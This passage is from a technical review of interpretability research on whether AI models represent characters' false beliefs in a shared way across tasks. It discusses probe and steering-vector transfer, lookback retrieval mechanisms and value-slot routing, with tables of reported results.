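This is the best result so far for transfer between video datasets, and it makes a purely dataset-specific shortcut less likely. But the questions have two options, so the unsteered model scored at chance. The published comparison also doesn't include a random vector or separate true-belief and false-belief scores. The intervention moves activations from wrong answers towards right ones, so it may improve multiple-choice answers in general. Both datasets use video, so transfer from text to video remains untested.

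### CARD: from what an agent saw to what it should do

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, apply a direction from one question type to another on the same scenes. In their grid world, Relay Chain, two agents each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and a third agent has to pass through both gates. A lever-holder should release the lever only after seeing the third agent cross. The model views four to eight frames and answers one of three questions: whether the lever-holder saw the crossing, whether it can know if the crossing happened, or what it should do next.

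Majumdar and colleagues call the direction for the first question "belief", although its label records what the agent saw. In Noor's story, the label would record whether she saw the swap, not what she thinks is in the pitcher. Probes for this label reached 78% to 94% accuracy in four open models. The team then steered 56 attention heads by 10 standard deviations in each direction and counted how often the two answers differed. The table shows this count as a percentage of 144 scenes with the first lever-holder.

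| Model | Belief direction, seeing question | Belief direction, knowledge question | Belief direction, action question | Action direction, action question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3 | 29.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3 | 29.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.9 | 29.9 | 5.6 | 0 |

The belief direction affected the knowledge question about as much as it affected the belief question, or more. Both questions are about what the agent could see, so this is transfer between similar questions. The direction hardly affected the action question, from which Majumdar and colleagues infer a routing failure, meaning that the models represent the partner's belief but do not use it to choose an action.

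The last column makes that inference doubtful. Even the direction learned from the action question itself changed no answers in any model, so the in-task ceiling for steering is zero, and the belief direction's failure cannot show whether belief affects the advice. Without steering, all four models advised both lever-holders to keep holding in every scene. If the models give "keep holding" a much higher probability than "release", steering could narrow the gap without changing the answer. Comparing the two probabilities with and without steering would reveal such an effect.

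Majumdar and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. The same method changed answers to questions about the number, shape and colour of objects, so it works in these models. Removing the belief direction from the activations also left the action answers nearly unchanged, though this would happen too if the models had a strong default answer.

They also tried 12 prompts, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, and counted a prompt as successful if the model chose the right action more than half the time in both conditions. They report that none succeeded, but their appendix gives scores of 70 and 86 for Gemma-4 with the second lever-holder, under a prompt that spells out the consequences of each mistake. If these are its true-belief and false-belief accuracies, the prompt met their criterion. Steering with the belief direction under that prompt would be a better test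 of routing, because the model would no longer give the same answer in every scene.

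## What a failed transfer shows

CARD's steering result could mean either that the models don't use what they represent about a partner's belief or that their default answer is too strong to shift. Most failed transfers are ambiguous in this way. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the general reason in 1906: an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also rests on assumptions about the instruments and conditions. If $T$ is the hypothesis that a model has an abstract belief variable and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the other assumptions, then

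$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow \text{transfer}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{no transfer} \Rightarrow \neg\,(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n).$$

A failed transfer shows that at least one of the claims behind the prediction is false, but not which one. These claims include Section 2's four assumptions about how and where the model stores the variable, and at least three more: that the probe found the variable rather than a cue, that the model can do the target task, and that its answers on that task depend on the variable. With Section 2's illustrative numbers, a failure would lower a 50% prior probability that the model has the abstract variable to 44%.

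However, blaming a failed transfer on an assumption leads to a prediction that researchers can test. For example, if the probe failed because it was at the wrong layer, it should work at another one.

### Finding the part at fault

The table lists the possible causes, roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive.

| Cause of the failure | Result that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| The model cannot do the target task | It rarely gets both versions of a story right, or it fails questions about plain facts in the same stories |
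| The direction is right but the threshold is wrong | The AUROC is high although accuracy is near 50% |
| The source probe fitted a local cue | The probe also fails on source-task stories rewritten without the cue |
| The belief is at another layer or word position | The frozen probe works at another layer or position, chosen on separate stories |
| The code is curved | Within the target task, a small neural network can read the belief but a linear probe cannot |
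| The code depends on context | Linear probes work within each task, and a rule fitted without belief labels predicts how the direction turns between them |
| The target answer does not use the variable | The frozen probe works, but replacing or removing the activations it reads leaves the answers unchanged |
| There is no shared variable | Each task has a working probe and vector of its own, no other check finds a fault, and removing one task's belief subspace leaves the other task's answers intact |

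The check for a local cue doesn't involve the target task. If a Forward Belief probe already fails when Noor is out on the terrace during the swap, we can't learn anything about ToMi from its failure there.

A context-dependent code is the hardest to tell from two separate variables. If the belief direction turned by 90° between belief questions and action questions, the probe scores would match those in Section 1's example of a model with a separate number for each task. The two cases differ in whether the change in direction can be predicted. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) solved a similar problem between models by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral sentences, with no labels for the concept, and using it to transfer probes. The transferred probes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the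 target model's own probes. A map between two question formats, fitted on stories in which nobody is mistaken, would show whether the belief direction turns with the rest of the activation space.

Steering can also fail because the best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

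where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages of the two classes and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that separates the classes well, and a very large one gives the plain average difference. Suppose the averages differ by 3 in one activation and by 1 in another, and the variances within each class are 9 and 1. The average difference is $(3, 1)$, but with $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives $(1/3, 1)$, because the first activation is noisy. The cosine between the two is only 0.6.

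They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, matching directions by how much each disturbed unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the average difference than those that worked best for probing. This may partly explain why Bortoletto and colleagues, who used average differences, got larger gains than Zhu and colleagues, who used probe weights, although the two teams also intervened in different places.

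The same result complicates claims that a model represents something without using it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can decode a state called audience expertise, but steering along the probe's direction doesn't change the output. The paper concludes that the model must encode the state without acting on it. But the probe's direction may have been the wrong one to steer along. Swapping whole activations between runs would be a better test, since it doesn't require guessing the direction.

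### Belief as a retrieval procedure

All of these causes rest on the assumption that a model with a general way of handling belief stores the result in the same place across tasks. The model might instead have a general procedure for working out what a character believes when a question requires it, and store the result in a place that depends on the current text.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a procedure of this kind. They wrote their own stories, called CausalToM, because changing one element of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if the character neither filled it nor saw it filled.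 In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the answer takes four steps:

1. The model tags each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", whatever the actual words are.
2. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle beside the tag for the drink. At "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup.
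3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and their tags move to the last token. Attention from there finds the earlier position with matching tags and brings back the drink's tag, "first drink".
4. The last token now holds "first drink" but not yet "beer". Attention finds the position with that tag and brings back the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. The earlier copy serves as an address, with the information to be retrieved next to it, and the later copy serves as a pointer. Attention connects them because the weight it gives to an earlier position $s$ from a later position $t$ grows with the match between the two:

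$$\text{attention}(t \rightarrow s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\, r_t) \cdot (W_K\, r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared.

The best evidence for the tag in the middle layers comes from an experiment that used two stories with different drinks. The right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, in one story and "tea", the first drink mentioned, in the other. The experiment copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but not the right answer to either question,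 so the copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink".

The team used further swaps to locate the earlier steps. Swapping the information stored at the two drinks made the model name the other drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Swapping the tags at the characters and containers had the same effect between layers 20 and 34, but only when the team held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

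### What visibility changes

Some CausalToM stories add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee. Without that sentence, the model would answer "unknown". The model marks the added sentence with a visibility ID. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the sentence's activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't changed the answer. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, only copying both worked, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match.

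It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues blocked attention to individual sentences and tentatively concluded that it retrieves Carla's tag. If so, the model uses what it stored about Carla to answer questions about Bob, and does not store "Bob believes coffee" when it processes the sentence saying that Bob can see Carla.

The team chose three models released in 2024 because they can do the task. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of questions correctly without visibility sentences and 92% with them. The figures were 96% and 91% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 88% and 97% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Swapping whole activation vectors gave similar results in all three models, but the team searched for the exact subspaces only in the 70B model. Llama-2-13B scored 33% and 12%, so the older models in the steering experiments may not use the same procedure. When the stories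 had three characters, containers and drinks, the three 2024 models still solved those without visibility sentences, but none consistently solved those with them.

CausalToM also does not test false beliefs, because each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it.

### The repeat on BigToM

This makes the team's repeat on BigToM's true-belief and false-belief questions especially important. They call it preliminary, and could carry out only some of the experiments, all on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The layers were similar:

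| What the swap located | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer's tag, at the last token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer's words, at the last token | after 56 | after 59 |
| The visibility ID, in its own sentence | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| The effect of visibility, at the question | after 31 | after 26 |

In one swap, the right answer to a story about Noor was "almond milk", the second option mentioned. The team inserted last-token activations from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", came first, and the model answered "oat milk", the first option in Noor's story. The code for "first" therefore carried over between unrelated stories.

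Prakash and colleagues report that the subspaces for the same kinds of information, including the one for the answer's tag, differ significantly between CausalToM and BigToM, and they leave the explanation to future work. This is the closest published case to a failed transfer where the model uses the same procedure on both datasets. A direction learned on CausalToM would probably miss the tag in BigToM, even though the tag has the same function in both.

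But they don't give a figure for the overlap or a score for a CausalToM subspace applied to BigToM. Some of the difference may also come from the method, because they built each subspace by selecting among the main axes of variation in a sample of activations, and those axes differ between texts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that steering vectors for the same function had low cosines with each other when the training runs differed only in their random seed. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse problem in Qwen-3.5 9B, where moderately aligned vectors had no effect. Learning two subspaces from separate halves of CausalToM would show how much disagreement to expect when the dataset stays the same.

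### Same steps, opposite answers

A fixed vector can fail even if both tasks use the same subspace. Suppose Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and leaves, and her coworker Leo replaces it with almond milk. Noor still believes the pitcher holds oat milk, but Leo knows it holds almond milk. The model uses the steps above to answer questions about either person. At the last token, one activation is $+1$ when the model has retrieved "first milk" and $-1$ when it has retrieved "second milk".

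A researcher trains a probe on stories told in this order to detect whether the character in the question has a false belief. The probe learns that $+1$ means yes. The target stories describe the same events in reverse order: the pitcher holds almond milk, Leo put it there while Noor was out, and Noor had filled the pitcher with oat milk before she left.

| Story | Question about | Right answer | Tag retrieved | Activation | Probe's verdict |
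| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In order | Noor | oat milk | first | $+1$ | false belief (right) |
| In order | Leo | almond milk | second | $-1$ | true belief (right) |
| Backwards | Noor | oat milk | second | $-1$ | true belief (wrong) |
| Backwards | Leo | almond milk | first | $+1$ | false belief (wrong) |

The model answers all four questions correctly by the same procedure, but the probe scores 100% on the source stories and 0% on the target stories. Steering fails in the same way. Adding 2 to the activation is meant to produce the outdated answer. It does so in the source stories, where it changes Leo's "almond milk" to "oat milk", but in the backward stories it changes Noor's correct "oat milk" to "almond milk".

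If half of the target stories used each order, the probe would score 50% overall and the vector would have no average effect. The researcher would probably conclude that the model shares no representation between the tasks. Scoring the two orders separately would reveal the mistake. Mention order could also make a direction transfer even if it doesn't represent belief. BigToM's template introduces the original state before the change, so a direction for "first mentioned" could transfer among all of BigToM's question types, and to ToMi stories that name the original container first.

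Real models probably don't retrieve entities by position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism uses the word the entity was paired with, and a reflexive one uses a pointer from the entity to itself. If so, a vector for position would work better in stories where the model relies more on position.

Researchers can test directly whether a model stores a belief while reading or works it out when asked. *Beyond Belief Nesting* describes a suitable method, segment hiding, which blocks attention from the question and answer tokens to one part of the prompt. A part counts as critical if hiding it lowers the log-probability of the model's original answer by more than 1 nat, which leaves the answer less than 37% as likely as before. Researchers could hide the sentence about whether Noor noticed the swap. If the model had already stored her belief in its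 activations for a later sentence, the answer's probability should hardly change. If the model works the belief out on demand, as the visibility lookback suggests, the original answer should become less likely.

### One slot for belief and reality

In July 2026, Steele, Wen and Han proposed a different account of how models separate belief from reality in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their main stories have one sentence about a character's belief and one about reality. For example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual colour. The two story sentences appear in random order, so the model can't succeed by always repeating the last colour.

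Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns a small subspace in which a swap changes the answer. With the model frozen, they train a projection $P$ onto the subspace so that

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + P\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x)$$

makes the model give the colour from the donor, a run on a different story. Only the part of the activations inside the subspace changes.

They first made this swap in stories that state the colour. A subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa. Transfer, averaged over the two directions where they differ, was 95% of full control in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. Each test had 96 items. With stories about materials instead of colours, transfer in Qwen2.5-14B was 94%. They call this subspace a value slot because it holds "blue" without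 specifying whether that is the colour Anna believes or the real one.

The team found the choice between belief and reality in the activations at the end of the question. The models normally complete a sentence such as "The cup is" with the real colour. When the team inserted activations from a context in which someone believes something about another object in another colour, the models always answered with the colour Anna believed in, not the colour from the other context. The inserted activations had changed whose perspective the models used, but not the content. The team calls the subspace responsible for this a router.

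A second router did the reverse, switching belief questions to reality. In the main tests, with 90 items per model, neither router kept more than 16% of its effect when used for the other's job, and the two were close to perpendicular. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B's activations during normal operation reduced the model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model relies on the router and that the intervention didn't just create a new way to change the answer.

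The team connects its slot to the lookback. When Anna's belief is stated in the text, the value goes straight into the slot. When the reader has to infer her belief from whom she saw painting the cup, a lookback supplies the value. Changing whom she saw changed the answer in at least 98.5% of cases in Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about what she saw left stated beliefs unchanged in at least 95% of cases. The router may correspond to the lookback's pointer, but testing this would require intervening on attention.

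The experiments didn't use BigToM, ToMi or any other outside dataset, and they included no questions about what a character will do. The prompts in the routing experiments also state the false belief outright, so the results don't show how the router behaves when a character has missed a change. Qwen2.5-7B answered accurately enough for the slot test on only one of five story samples, though the 14B version did on all five. Inserting the belief router into a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted Qwen's answers.

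If the account is right, what a probe finds depends on where it looks:

- At the colour word, a direction for "blue" should read both believed blue and real blue.
- At the end of the question, a probe should find whose perspective the question calls for but not necessarily what that person believes.
- At the end of a statement, where Zhu's and Bortoletto's teams recorded activations, the model has to compare the statement with one person's version of events. Nobody has shown how the slot and the routers appear there.

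Decoding can also succeed in the wrong place. In layers 1–28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished the belief sentence from the reality sentence with 100% accuracy, even though the value slot at that position doesn't select between them.

Higher-order questions may need a separate router. In Qwen2.5-14B, the router for first-order beliefs had no effect on second-order questions, which ask what one character thinks another believes, and the router for second-order questions had no effect on first-order ones. A steering vector for "answer from the character's perspective" could therefore fail on second-order questions even if they use the same slot as first-order questions.

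### When steering misses what the model uses

A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports a misleading steering failure. It used the same kind of story with other contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding a steering vector, the average difference between the two contexts, changed the answer in 48% of cases. Twenty random vectors of the same length changed it in 16% to 58% of cases, so the steering vector did no better than chance. But swaps in a learned four-dimensional subspace at the same layer changed the answer every time, compared with 58% for a random direction. The steering result alone would have wrongly suggested that nothing at that layer controls which colour the model gives.

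Another of their experiments is relevant to the step from belief questions to action questions. They gave the model a colour and a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the recipient it infers.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Changes the reported colour | Changes the recipient |
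| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | recipient | 29% | 100% |

Both answers depend on the same colour word, but the model accesses it through different features. These results come from single training runs on small models, and the rule isn't about belief. But if belief works similarly, a vector learned by changing what a model reports about Noor's belief could fail to change its prediction of her actions, even though the report and the prediction come from one stored value. A researcher who saw this failed transfer from Forward Belief to Forward Action might blame the wrong assumption.

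### Which simpler explanations survive a success

A successful transfer is also hard to interpret, because anything the source and target share could explain it. The table lists explanations that would remain possible after successful probing, successful steering or both, with a way to check each one.

| What the direction might represent | Check |
| --- | --- |
| A cue in the wording, or the fact that the character missed a change | Lies, wrong labels and absences |
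| The option mentioned first | The same stories told backwards |
| The right answer to any question | A vector learned from geography questions |
| A value such as "oat milk", believed or real | Questions about reality in the same stories |
| Any context other than present reality | Paintings, dreams, photographs and the past |
| A simpler belief than the question asks about | Questions on which the two beliefs differ |
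| What the character last saw | Beliefs based on testimony |

Experiments directly support the explanation about contexts. Steele and colleagues trained subspaces on beliefs, hypothetical situations, pictures and the past, then tested each one unchanged on the other contexts. On a scale where 0 is a random subspace and 1 is full control, the average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was no weaker than transfer between other kinds of context. A direction learned from what Alice believes may therefore work just as well for what a painting shows.

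That would count against a variable specific to belief, but the evidence has limits. The stories state each belief outright, and in the team's other experiments 3B models couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. A model that can make this inference might represent belief differently. Running the false-photograph and false-sign stories from Section 3 on larger models would test this.

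*Beyond Belief Nesting* already provides a check for beliefs about beliefs. It classifies a question as shortcut-solvable if the correct answer matches the answer to a shorter chain of beliefs, the outermost or innermost character's own belief, or the real state of the world. All other questions are shortcut-resistant. A first-order belief direction that succeeds only on shortcut-solvable questions is not detecting nested beliefs.

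### Three theories and four outcomes

Frozen probes and transferred vectors can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes. No study appears to have reported both scores for the same model and pair of belief tasks, so the entries below are predictions and replies.

| Outcome | Theory-theorist | Simulation theorist | Defender of behaviour rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both transfer | One belief state serves both tasks | The model stores Noor's view as it stores facts, with a marker for whose view it is | One broad rule covers both tasks, such as "people act on what they last saw" |
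| Only the probe transfers | The belief is there, but the vector was a poor way to change it | The content is shared, but another part of the model selects the perspective | The model registers the belief as a by-product and answers by separate rules |
| Only steering transfers | The later steps are shared, but the probe read a cue or had the wrong threshold | The vector switches perspective and has no content for a probe to read | The vector favours outdated answers whatever the task |
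| Neither transfers | The theory is a shared procedure, not a stored direction | The model runs a new simulation for each question | Each task has its own rule, as expected |

Each side has a reply to every result in the table, so no single result can settle the question. But each side takes on different further commitments depending on which reply it gives.

If both transfer, the behaviour-rule view becomes the hardest to defend. The broad rule must still fail in some cases, and lies and wrong labels are the natural ones to test. The shared value slot fits simulation theory's prediction from Section 2, but the separate routers for belief and reality are compatible with both of the other views, because each needs some way to keep Noor's perspective apart from the facts.

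Overlap between attention heads could provide further evidence. *Mechanist* (2026) distinguishes personal belief from attributed belief and identifies heads in Pythia that matter for each. In Pythia-1B, the effect of masking the corresponding heads tracked the development of both abilities between training steps 2,000 and 143,000. A large overlap between the two sets of heads would favour simulation, while a small one would count against the version of simulation in which a model attributes beliefs using the same machinery it uses to have them.

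If the probe transfers but the steering vector does not, the theory-theorist can point to the sorting-rule experiment, where the model reached the same value through different features. But if that explains the failure, some intervention on the value should change the action. If swapping whole activations leaves the action unchanged in a model that predicts actions well, the supposed belief state does not help explain behaviour. A theory-theorist can then hardly call it a belief, since the theory defines belief partly by what it leads people to do.

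If only steering transfers, the behaviour-rule reply should be considered first, because it already fits some data. Mistral-7B's gain on false-belief questions in Backward Belief came with a slightly larger loss on true-belief ones. The other two sides' explanations apply only if steering raises $t + f - 1$, the measure of discrimination from Section 5.

If neither the probe nor the steering vector transfers, a theory-theorist can appeal to accounts that treat a theory as something like a language. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) models theories of mind as variants of a small programming language with a construct called "thinks". Removing one rule from the language's grammar gives a variant in which nobody can have a false belief, which the paper suggests as a model of how three-year-olds understand minds. A program can use the same construct in every task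 but store the results in different places, so these accounts don't predict a fixed belief direction.

It does predict a shared procedure, which researchers could look for using the method from the lookback experiments. They could copy activations from a belief question into an action question and check whether the prediction follows the copied tag, as it did when "thrilling plot" led to "oat milk". They could also use Section 2's training test, since fine-tuning on one kind of belief question should change the answers to others if the procedure is shared. If a model is good at both tasks, but the copied activations have no effect at any layer and fine-tuning improves only the questions it covers, separate rules are the better explanation for that model.
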